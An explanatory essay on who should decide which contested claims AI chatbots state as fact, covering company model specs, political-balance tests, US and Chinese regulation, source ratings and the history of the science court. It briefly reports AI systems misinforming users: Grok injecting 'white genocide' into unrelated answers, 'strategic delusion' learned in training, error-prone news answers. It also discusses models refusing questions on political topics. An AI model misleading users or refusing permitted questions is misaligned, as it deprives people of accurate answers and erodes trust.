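# Who should settle which contested claims AI models state as fact: science courts, consensus conferences and citizen panels

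## What does it mean for an AI model to state a contested claim as fact?

AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are often asked about contested claims. A contested claim has a factual answer, but a sizeable group of experts, citizens or officials disagrees on it. For example, economists have argued for decades about whether raising the minimum wage destroys jobs. A model asked about this can tell the user that people disagree, or it can state an answer as fact, just as it would state the date the Second World War ended. The claims that a model states as true, without attributing them to anyone or presenting them as disputed, make up its factual baseline.

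AI companies currently make most of the decisions about what goes into the baseline, under pressure from governments. Three older kinds of institution could take over some of these decisions. In a science court, expert advocates argue a factual dispute in public before scientist judges from neighbouring fields. In a consensus conference, a Danish format, a lay panel of about 12 to 16 people questions experts and writes an agreed report. In a mini-public, a panel of citizens chosen by lot studies an issue before giving a view. None of these governs a major AI model today, so the case for or against each rests mostly on its record in other fields.

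This question matters more as more people use chatbots to look things up. In October 2026 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told a journalism conference that many people may come to treat chatbots as a "truth oracle" in about a decade, though he called this neither inevitable nor necessarily good. *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the talk and cites a Pew survey in which 10% of Americans already treated chatbots this way. Narayanan expects "virtually all" plain factual questions, such as who is running for office, to go to chatbots, and he leaves the contested ones to journalists. But users ask chatbots both kinds of question and get answers to both, so somebody has to separate the contested questions from the plain ones before any journalist is involved.

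Mistakes also spread further when chatbots repeat them. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a case from the 2026 US elections in which Washington Post reporters found chatbots relying on an obscure one-man website and repeating some of its errors. The site's owner meant no harm, but his pages happened to suit the way language models pick their sources. A chatbot's errors are also harder to catch than a newspaper's. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) points out that every reader of an article sees the same words, whereas a chatbot can tell a falsehood to the people who know least about a subject and the truth to those who would have noticed.

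### Five forms an answer can take

Suppose a user asks whether astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. A model can state flatly that they did. It can say how confident it is ("I am about 90% sure they did") or attribute the claim to a source ("According to NASA, they did"). It can present several views, such as NASA's and that of people who think a film crew staged the landing. Or it can refuse to answer and say that it does not take sides.

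Most readers will find four of those five answers odd, because each treats a settled claim as less than settled. Ninety per cent leaves a one-in-ten chance of a hoax, which is far more doubt than the evidence allows. "According to NASA" distances the speaker from the claim, which is only necessary if the claim might be wrong. Presenting two views side by side suggests that the evidence for each is about equally strong. Refusing to answer implies that the Moon landing is a subject on which a careful person keeps quiet.

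On an open question, by contrast, the mistake is to state one answer as fact. Nobody knows how common life is in the universe, so a model that answers "very common" is overclaiming. Presenting several views is better, but whoever shapes the answer still has to choose which views to include and how much space to give each. Giving a probability can also be overclaiming. Evans and colleagues imagine a speaker who has considered all the evidence and puts the probability that God exists at exactly 72%. Although unsure whether God exists, this speaker is very sure of the estimate, so a listener has little reason to look further.

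A model comes closest to neutrality when it refuses every question on a topic. A chatbot that declines all medical questions implies nothing about vaccines in particular, but it is also not very useful. Once it answers most medical questions and declines a few, its refusals mark those few as doubtful or dangerous. Any model that people would want to use therefore has a factual baseline, whether or not anyone wrote one.

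### Honesty and truthfulness

One might hope to avoid the whole problem by asking only that models be honest. Evans and colleagues, most of them then at Oxford, explain why that falls short. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- A model is honest if it states S only when it believes S.
- A model is undeluded if it believes S only when S is true.
- A model is truthful if it states S only when S is true.

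A model that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, since it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is so. Without the second property the guarantee fails, and a perfectly honest model can state falsehoods all day. (In practice Evans and colleagues call a model truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, because nothing that makes many statements gets them all right.)

A language model's beliefs, if "belief" is the right word, come from its training. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, then adjust it by rewarding answers that human raters or other models score highly. Suppose the scoring happens to favour a false claim, and the developer also penalises the model for stating anything it does not believe. The model then earns the most reward by believing the false claim, because it can state the claim without being penalised. Evans and colleagues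 call this outcome "strategic delusion". It can happen by accident or because a developer intends it, and in both cases the model passes the honesty check.

So an honest model passes on what it learned in training. If the people who chose the texts and wrote the raters' instructions got a claim wrong, the model will repeat their mistake and still be honest.

Truthfulness is the stricter demand, and people can check it without working out what a machine believes, though they do need to know what is true. Evans and colleagues concede that no one fully knows this, so they target "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could have recognised as such. They also sketch institutions to judge these statements, and suggest penalising only overconfidence on questions the judges cannot settle. They would fault a model for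 asserting, "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment." They would let it say that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, as long as it adds that many people read the evidence differently. A model could even suggest that the Earth is flat, if it presented this as its own impression and mentioned that almost every scientist disagrees.

All this works once somebody has sorted the questions into settled and unsettled. Evans and colleagues count a question as settled mainly when it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. That test is sensible, but it lets investigators decide what is settled and gives no weight to citizens or officials who have not looked into the matter, however numerous or powerful they are. Someone must also judge whose investigation was thorough.

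### Four test claims

People disagree about claims for different reasons, and a body that handles one kind of dispute well may handle another badly. Four claims make a fair test of how a body handles different kinds of dispute.

The first is that childhood vaccines do not cause autism. Experts agree on this, but some officials and part of the public do not. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies from 2010 to 2025 and found no causal link, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to tell the public the same, on a page quoted by Good Morning America which said that studies had shown "no link". The agency replaced that page on 19 November 2025, under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time opponent of vaccines. The new page, CDC's *Autism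 and Vaccines*, calls the agency's earlier position "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers had not ruled out a link. The agency kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk and a footnote explaining that it had an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee to keep it.

The CDC's argument has some support. It cites a 2012 review in which the Institute of Medicine found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, the agency acknowledges that reviewers found no association and rated the evidence as strong, but it disputes the quality of the studies. The larger problem is that no vaccine could meet the agency's standard of proof for any illness, because researchers can never wholly rule out a small effect.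 *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), a FactCheck.org article, concludes that the new page is the misleading one. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for the rise in autism. Yet Kennedy's own research project had produced no evidence of a link, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

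Public opinion on vaccines is less settled than the political fight suggests. In May, the health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 2,480 US adults. Two-thirds had heard that MMR vaccines "have been proven" to cause autism, but fewer than one in ten firmly believed any of the vaccine myths in the poll, according to CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large 'malleable middle' on vaccine misinformation*. KFF also found that people who regularly use social media or AI for health information were generally more likely to believe the myths. That does not show that chatbots misled them, since people who distrust doctors may be more likely to ask a chatbot.

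The second claim is that a moderate rise in the minimum wage costs few jobs. Economists have plenty of data on this and still disagree, partly because they have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without the rise. The third is that SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, escaped from a laboratory. This is a question of fact, but investigators outside China lack much of the evidence that could decide it. The fourth is that nuclear power is safe. This is phrased as a fact but includes a value judgement, because "safe" means that the risk is acceptable, and researchers can't determine what risk people should accept by counting deaths.

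For each claim a model could give at least two answers:

| Claim | An answer that treats it as settled | An answer that treats it as open |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and autism | "Childhood vaccines do not cause autism." | "The WHO's experts find no link, but the CDC says that studies have not ruled one out." |
| Minimum wage | "A moderate rise costs few jobs." | "Economists disagree. Many find small losses or none after a moderate rise, and others find larger ones, especially among young workers." |
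| Origin of SARS-CoV-2 | "The virus escaped from a laboratory." | "Nobody has shown where it came from. It may have spread from an animal or escaped from a laboratory." |
| Nuclear power | "Nuclear power is safe." | "It has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity. Whether that makes it safe depends on how you weigh a rare but large accident." |

The open answer is clearly better for the virus and for nuclear power. It is probably better for the minimum wage too, although a model that only reports disagreement leaves out how much depends on the size of the increase. On vaccines the open answer is worse. It accurately reports what the WHO and the CDC have said, but a reader will assume that two groups of experts weighed the same studies and disagreed. Evans and colleagues would count that as a failure of "broad truthfulness", which includes not using true statements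 to mislead. But they consider broad truthfulness too vague to enforce, and their narrower standard, which prohibits only false statements, would allow the answer. They hope users will catch such cases by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind, but this helps only users who already suspect something.

### Four criteria for a body that decides

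A verdict is a body's published finding on a contested claim, which can be that the claim is still open. Anyone choosing among bodies will first want to know how accurate each body's verdicts are, including how often it correctly finds a claim open. Accuracy is hard to measure on an unresolved dispute because measuring it requires already knowing the answer. The useful evidence comes from old disputes that later research has settled and from test questions with known answers.

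The second criterion is legitimacy, the right to have a verdict accepted. Polls about trust do not measure legitimacy directly, because people sometimes accept the word of a body that lacks this right and ignore one that has it. Representativeness is how closely a panel matches the population it speaks for. Resistance to capture is how hard it would be for a party with a stake in the verdict to control the body, or what its members see and decide.

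A body can do well on one of these and badly on another, as the vaccine dispute shows. The CDC is a public agency under an elected president, so it has a better formal claim to speak for Americans than any private association. But its verdict of November 2025 went against the weight of the evidence, and it showed poor resistance to capture by reversing its position under a health secretary who had campaigned against vaccines for years. Its public status did not bring acceptance either. That same month, SSRS surveyed 1,006 adults for the Annenberg Public Policy Center and asked whose advice on vaccine safety they would be more likely to accept if the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA), an unelected doctors' organisation, contradicted each other. Of those surveyed, 35% chose the AMA, 16% chose the CDC and about half chose neither.

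The WHO's committee has the opposite profile, in that it got the evidence right but is a small group of international experts who represent no public. A good opinion poll is representative by design, but its respondents need not know much about the subject. The Independent's *Nearly half of Americans hold some form of vaccine skepticism, poll finds* (2026) reports that 46% of US adults surveyed agreed that the facts on vaccines "are still up for debate", while 39% thought the science clear. The pollsters had paired each option with a view on whether enforcing or questioning vaccination does damage, so some respondents may have been choosing a policy rather than judging the facts. Still, a chatbot company that let those respondents set its baseline would tell users that the matter is open. A coin toss is fully resistant to capture, but it is neither informed nor representative.

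How much each criterion should count depends on the claim. Counting deaths per unit of electricity doesn't require a panel that mirrors the population. But whether that count makes nuclear power safe depends on how much risk people are willing to live with, and a committee of engineers has no more right to decide that than the people who live near the reactor.

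## Who decides now what models state as fact?

For now, AI companies decide most of what their models state as fact. They write rules for how the models should handle facts and disputes, then train the models to follow them, though the training only partly works. Businesses that build products on a model can override some of the rules, and governments have begun to set conditions. When a chatbot searches the web before answering, its answer also depends a good deal on which websites it finds.

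### The companies' rules

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a rulebook for its models. The *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) sorts questions by type. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on good sources and emphasise the "positions with the strongest scientific support". On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give context without taking a side, although it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, it should make the best case for each and divide its attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

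Acceptance usually matches the evidence, but a large part of the US public thinks it is still an open question whether vaccines cause autism, even though the evidence is heavily against it. If OpenAI means acceptance among researchers, ChatGPT should state flatly that childhood vaccines do not cause autism, but if it means acceptance among the public, the doubters should get a large share of the answer. The flat-Earth example suggests that OpenAI means researchers. But OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes objectivity on topics with "competing political, cultural, or ideological viewpoints" as helping users explore several perspectives instead of giving them a single answer. Vaccines are now such a topic, so a model has to classify the question as factual or political before it can apply the right rule, and the rules give little help with that.

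OpenAI warns against false balance. Where there is no "valid opposing perspective", it says the model should answer directly, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". But the worked examples are easy: tall people should be allowed to play sports, and it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. They don't help much with the minimum wage, where the opposing perspective is plainly valid but some versions of it have better evidence than others.

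The company also counts refusing to answer as a way of taking sides. If a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre. It breaks the rules if it declines or talks only about the square's ceremonial history.

OpenAI has revised the rulebook since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the current edition, which arranges the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This is close to what Evans and colleagues call honesty, so it leaves open whether what the model "knows" is true. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the current edition with an earlier one line by line and,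 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the two "philosophically and practically similar", which suggests that the older wording is still a fair guide to the company's approach.

Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its Claude models a constitution. In the version it published in January 2026, the company asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally to keep its own opinions on hot-button issues to itself, much as a judge or civil servant would. Claude should hold back mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The company adds that this reticence does not excuse false balance, so where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so, even if some people will dislike the answer.

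Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. A model following this rule could go on saying that vaccines do not cause autism after the CDC changed its website. It could also contradict the WHO if it judged the studies differently. This places a lot of trust in judgement the model acquired in training, and the constitution does not provide for any outside body to check it.

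### Who can change the rules

Both companies write their own rules. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and dozens have contributed text. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), final approval comes from "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders", including research, safety, legal and communications. The public can send feedback, which OpenAI credits with many changes, but the company makes the decision. Anthropic has consulted outsiders without giving them a veto. It has asked outside experts, as well as its own models, to comment on the constitution, and it once trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI.

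Publishing the rules at least lets people argue with them, a point the legal scholar Yuval Shany makes in Anthropic's favour. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he praises the constitution for its detail in a field where secrecy is normal, and notes that it includes matters a company might prefer not to discuss, such as the general precedence of Anthropic's interests over those of users. He also thinks it could have been more transparent. By the previous section's criteria, publication makes capture easier to spot, but it gives a company no additional right to decide for everyone else what counts as settled.

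Businesses that build products on these models can also override some of the published rules. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults, which an explicit instruction can override. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and the correct reply is a firm no. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. In another example, a business tells the model to hide which system it runs on, and the model should comply "without trying to police the truth", although the business may be breaking OpenAI's separate usage policies. OpenAI promises not to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover products built by other firms. Anthropic also lets businesses switch off Claude's usual balance,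 for instance in an app for practising debates, but it does not let them use Claude to give users false information that could deceive them.

The models do not always follow the rules either. OpenAI admits that its products do not yet fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind a change in the text or teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it cannot cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of test scenarios, released by two of the company's employees, that measure how well models follow the Spec. A model could do well on these tests and still be wrong about the minimum wage, since the Spec has no entry on it.

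A company can also change its model's answers quickly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. People noticed within hours because the answers were so odd. Users would probably have had no way to notice a subtler change, such as a slightly more confident tone about where Covid-19 came from.

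### Tests of political balance

Few outsiders can see how a company trains its models, so they test the answers instead. Most of these tests measure political balance. Anthropic has published one that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, with the same task written from opposite political sides in each pair. For example, one prompt might be for an essay on why the Democrats' approach to health care is better, and the other for an essay on why the Republicans' is better. Another model then grades whether the two replies are equally helpful and well argued. It also records whether each reply mentions opposing views and whether the tested model refused the request.

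Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, according to Fortune (2025). The grader was a Claude model, so Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite but did not do what was asked, for example because it only remarked that the issue was complex. The Claude grader marked such pairs as failures. Its reading fits the purpose of the test better, since giving one side a polite non-answer is not equal treatment.

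The Washington Post tried something simpler in June 2026. Its reporters put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the arguments in each answer into left-leaning and right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the scores, which look very different from Anthropic's:

| Company | Pairs judged even-handed (Anthropic, 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post, 2026) |
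|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4) | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | not tested | 50% (Arya) |

The tests cover different models, but they differ mainly in their prompts. A model that writes two equally good essays when asked to argue for and against higher taxes on the rich gets full marks from Anthropic. If the same model says "yes" when a user asks whether taxes on the rich should rise, the Post counts a left-leaning answer. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post also limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second opinion. Many users would get a longer and perhaps more balanced reply.

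Neither test checks which claims a model treats as settled. Suppose one model states that vaccines do not cause autism and another describes the question as open. Each can write equally polished essays for and against school vaccine mandates, so both can earn the same score from Anthropic, although the second will misinform anyone who asks whether vaccines cause autism. On a test like the Post's, the second model might even score higher because it presents both sides. The Decoder raises a similar worry, noting that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with the scientific consensus.

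Other tests of political bias also don't show whether a model has its facts right. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI's own test checks whether a model voices personal political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers a contested topic from one side, and complains that the company never defines "bias". For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave chatbots the Political Compass Test, a quiz that places people on two ideological scales.

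The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a more careful standard, under which as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective. This works well for the minimum wage but badly for vaccines, since people who believe vaccines are linked to autism may not approve of any answer that rules out a link. Somebody still has to decide beforehand which topics count as controversial.

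Balance tests are better at detecting when an owner has skewed a model's answers. Grok leaned left on many of the Post's questions but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's public views. The Decoder infers that someone at the company intervened on purpose. That is plausible, but one topic is weak evidence.

### The US government as customer and regulator

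In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists some failures that prompted it, including a model that would not misgender someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI uses nearly the same case in its Spec.

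The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025, in memo M-26-04. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy, a description of the model and guidance for users. They also need a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The documents can help an agency see how a vendor shaped its model, but they can't help it decide whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment.

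A government may choose what it buys, and almost anyone would want a truthful model, but the phrase "reliable information" is hard to apply. If the CDC's website counts as reliable, then the information on vaccines and autism is contradictory, and a model that states the WHO's finding without qualification has failed to acknowledge uncertainty. If the website doesn't count, a federal agency enforcing the contract has to assume that another federal agency is wrong. Vendors may also prefer to train one model for all their customers, in which case the government's reading of the phrase would affect people who never agreed to it.

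The administration has also turned to consumer protection law, which covers more than the models the government buys. In Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, it argued that state laws against algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful answers. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement on the "suppression of accuracy".

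There is a good argument for applying deception law here. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company deceives customers when it says or omits something likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter that affects their choices. Suppose a firm advertises its chatbot as the most accurate available, then trains it to avoid a true but embarrassing finding. Its customers cannot see the change and would want to know. Disclosure is the natural remedy, since a firm that openly explains how it adjusts answers does not mislead its customers.

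But to show that a company suppressed an accurate answer, a regulator first has to know which answer was accurate. It can send a mislabelled food to a laboratory, but to judge an answer about the origin of SARS-CoV-2 it would have to settle a dispute that intelligence agencies and virologists have not settled. On vaccines, an official who trusts the CDC's new page could regard a model's flat denial of any link as suppression. Even if the FTC never took that view, a cautious company might soften its answers. Disclosure offers less protection than it seems to, because a model's answers result from a huge number of training decisions, and no company could list them all in a form that customers would read.

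A policy statement does not bind courts as a statute does, so judges would make the final decision on whether it displaces a state law. The First Amendment may also limit what the government can do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not interfere with private speech to improve the balance of views. That case concerned social media feeds, and extending it to chatbots is an inference.

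### China's approach

China's government regulates model answers more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures prohibit false information and content that undermines national unity or the state's authority, and they call for more accurate answers. These requirements can conflict when a user asks about Tiananmen Square, so a company trying to meet all of them has an incentive to make its model decline to answer.

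The authorities anticipated that companies might have their models refuse too many questions to be safe. A technical document from February 2024 told companies to keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. So a company cannot block all political questions, and its model has to answer many of them in ways the state considers acceptable.

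The Post's method would miss all of this. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, looked like a slightly milder ChatGPT in the results because questions about taxes and the death penalty don't touch the subjects Beijing cares about most. China's system does well on one narrow point, which is that everyone knows who is responsible for the rules. It fails on resistance to capture by design, because the government is a party to many of the disputes it decides.

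### The sources a chatbot relies on

Many chatbots now search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. The choice of pages then partly determines what they state as fact, as a written rule might, often without anyone deliberately deciding it. An obscure one-man website came to shape some chatbots' answers about the 2026 elections in this way.

In a 2025 project run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had a significant issue, defined as one that could materially mislead the user. The problems included poor sourcing and missing context as well as plain errors. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and judged them by their own professional standards, so other assessors might have been more lenient. The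 models have also improved a great deal since the tests.

Chatbots did better in a newer test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. NPR found that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". Because the events were recent, the models could not have relied only on their training. But each question had a known answer, so the test measured whether chatbots repeat falsehoods that fact-checkers have already identified. It has little bearing on how they handle unresolved disputes.

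NPR ran the test with NewsGuard, which also supplied the fact-checks NPR used to judge the answers. NewsGuard's journalists rate news websites out of 100 on criteria such as whether a site corrects its errors and names its owner. The company sells those ratings, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that chatbots need help choosing sources. The chatbots did well and NPR reviewed the answers itself, so there is no sign that this interest affected the result. The interest would matter more if an AI company gave NewsGuard or a competitor a permanent role.

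The power of that role would depend on how the company used the ratings. If a chatbot displays a score beside each link, users can ignore it or look up the reasons. If the company removes low-scoring sites before the model reads anything, users never learn what is missing, and the rating firm has in effect decided part of what the model states as fact. Ratings also apply to whole websites rather than to the particular claims in dispute. A government health agency would normally deserve a high score, but a chatbot that relied on the CDC's reputation would have changed its answer on autism in November 2025 with no new study to justify the change.

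## How would a science court work, and what happened when it was tried?

An AI company that doesn't want to settle a dispute itself, or to follow whichever agency is in charge, could ask scientists to argue it in public before other scientists. Arthur Kantrowitz, who headed the Avco-Everett research laboratory, proposed this in 1967 as a way of advising governments on decisions that mix science with politics and can't wait until scientists agree. Governments usually sent such questions to expert committees, which Kantrowitz distrusted because their members often had fixed views already and rarely had to answer to the public.

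Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces how the idea developed. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political parts, keep the people who argue a case apart from the people who judge it, and publish the result. Hardly anyone took notice at first. In 1975 he published a fuller version, with cross-examination and a permanent group of judges, which found an audience because Americans had grown used to seeing experts contradict each other. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, remembers an advertisement in the New York Times listing hundreds of scientists who opposed nuclear power, and another listing hundreds who supported it.

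Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, had independently thought of nearly the same procedure. In 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force to work out the details, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. Journalists called the procedure the "science court", a name Kantrowitz never liked.

### The 1976 procedure

Somebody first has to choose a dispute and pay for the hearing. The task force wanted funding independent of both sides and suggested that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much US research, pay for the first case. Somebody then has to phrase the dispute as a question of fact. In an example from *Can Government Deal with Science?* (Martin, 1979), the court could consider whether the sweetener saccharin causes cancer in people, how often and under what circumstances, but not whether to ban it.

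Next the court invites interested groups to apply to represent each side, and chooses among them much as a government agency chooses contractors. The judges are established scientists from neighboring fields. This is a compromise between expertise and neutrality, because people who know enough about a question to judge it usually already have a view on the answer. For saccharin, a judge might be a statistician or a cell biologist who had never worked on sweeteners. A neutral referee runs the hearing. The task force proposed a scientist for this job too, with a lawyer as adviser, so that scientists would stay in charge.

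Each side then writes down the facts it considers relevant, and the other side can accept or challenge each statement. The court treats the accepted statements as agreed and holds a hearing only on the challenged ones. At the hearing, the advocates present their evidence and question each other, aloud or in writing.

Finally, the judges publish a report that lists the uncontested statements, the contested statements with the judges' finding on each, and the points on which the evidence does not allow a finding. The judges may suggest research to fill the gaps, but they make no policy recommendations. The task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*), but it hoped for a credible technical basis for decisions that could not wait.

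The court's report would suit a language model fairly well. An AI company could have its model state as fact both the uncontested statements and those the judges upheld, and present the rest as open.

### Why the government never tested it

In September 1976 about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead was its most famous critic when she arrived but, by Mazur's account, ended up endorsing a trial. By the following January, the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Both presidential candidates had supported the principle, but after Jimmy Carter took office his staff had other priorities, and the plan for a full test faded.

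People disagree about why. A 1993 US government report, quoted by Field, attributed it largely to doubt that scientific issues can be separated from policy. Kantrowitz blamed politicians, who he thought did not want to create an institution they might be unable to control. That explanation obviously suited him, but it fits the timing at least as well as the report's does, since the scientific societies still supported the idea when the White House lost interest.

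### Minnesota, X-rays and fusion

The best-known attempt took place in Minnesota, where farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line across the west of the state. In early 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A small grant paid for a mediator, who tried to get the power companies and the protesters to agree on terms. At least some of the protesters liked the idea. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* describes a December 1977 issue of their newsletter with articles in favour of a science court and a halt to construction. But the two sides never agreed on a procedure, and the attempt was over by the spring of 1978, before any judges had sat or any factual question had been settled.

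Critics took the failure in Minnesota as proof that science courts don't work, while supporters replied that the dispute had gone too far before anyone proposed one. The case shows that a voluntary court can fail before it hears any evidence. Because this one did, we can't tell how good the judges' findings would have been.

Kantrowitz claimed two successes from the same decade. He said that the threat of a science court brought together doctors who disagreed about routine X-ray screening for breast cancer in women under 50, and that professional societies changed their official advice after the doctors discussed the evidence. He also said that the predecessor of the US Department of Energy had used a science court to compare designs for fusion reactors. Jurs relies on Kantrowitz's account for both cases. The first case involved no hearing. In the second, an agency was choosing between engineering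 proposals that it was paying for, which is easier to organise than a hearing on a public controversy.

### The university trials

Mazur ran a small trial of his own at Syracuse, on whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines damage health. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists at a local veterans' hospital, had been warning that the fields did. Other scientists had testified against them at the same official hearings for three years, but the two sides had never communicated directly.

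Mazur asked Becker and Marino for a list of their factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list. The opponents thought the new version was much better and suggested further changes. The exchange also cleared up some disagreements that were only about wording, and one side discovered that it had misunderstood the other's position. Mazur stopped there, without settling whether the fields were harmful, because he had wanted to find out whether the factual issues could be isolated and was satisfied that they could.

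Kantrowitz held hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the health effects of chemicals leaking at Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" plan for missile defence. They resembled university seminars with a ban on discussing policy. Jurs also mentions a review of bovine growth hormone at the University of Washington. Mazur thought the hearings he knew of had worked well, and students and members of the public apparently found them educational. But nothing was at stake in any of these exercises, and a company whose product might be banned would probably argue less politely.

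Mazur observed that in every case the side losing the political fight wanted a hearing and the winning side had to be pushed into it. This would make it hard to predict who would attend a revived science court's hearing on vaccines and autism. One would normally expect doctors to stay away to avoid giving their opponents a platform, but the people who doubt vaccines now have the CDC's website and the president on their side, so by Mazur's rule they have little to gain from a hearing. The court could find a stand-in to argue the missing side's case, but the people who stayed away could then disown the result.

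Mazur also concluded that the court could do without judges. Once the two sides had compared their statements, only a few disputes remained, and those were always ones that nobody could resolve with the evidence available, usually because the data did not exist. Judges would only have written "not answerable" beside each. A referee could instead help the two sides write one list of facts they agreed on and another of claims they disputed.

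That may be enough for a legislator, who can read both lists and ask questions, but not for a chatbot, because without judges either side can keep a claim from being counted as settled. An advocate who refused to accept that vaccines do not cause autism could move that claim to the disputed list whatever the studies found. Mazur's experience was with disputes where the data really were missing. Field, who had been a witness at Leesburg, also doubts that talks would succeed without someone who could rule, since the side that benefits from the status quo has little reason to bargain unless it might lose.

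### Can anyone separate facts from values?

Critics attacked this part of the plan most often. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that people can separate facts from values only on questions of simple measurement, which they seldom fight over or already have good ways to settle. The hard disputes are about probabilities, where a scientist's values can influence the answer more.

Mazur was puzzled that people still said in 1993 that facts couldn't be separated from values. In the trials he and Kantrowitz ran, people had no serious trouble separating them. At Kantrowitz's hearing on Love Canal, for example, they could ask whether the chemicals had made residents ill without discussing what to do for the residents or to the chemical industry. Mazur granted that all human discussion involves values, but he was only trying to remove the obvious kind, where people who want a certain policy come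 up with facts to suit it.

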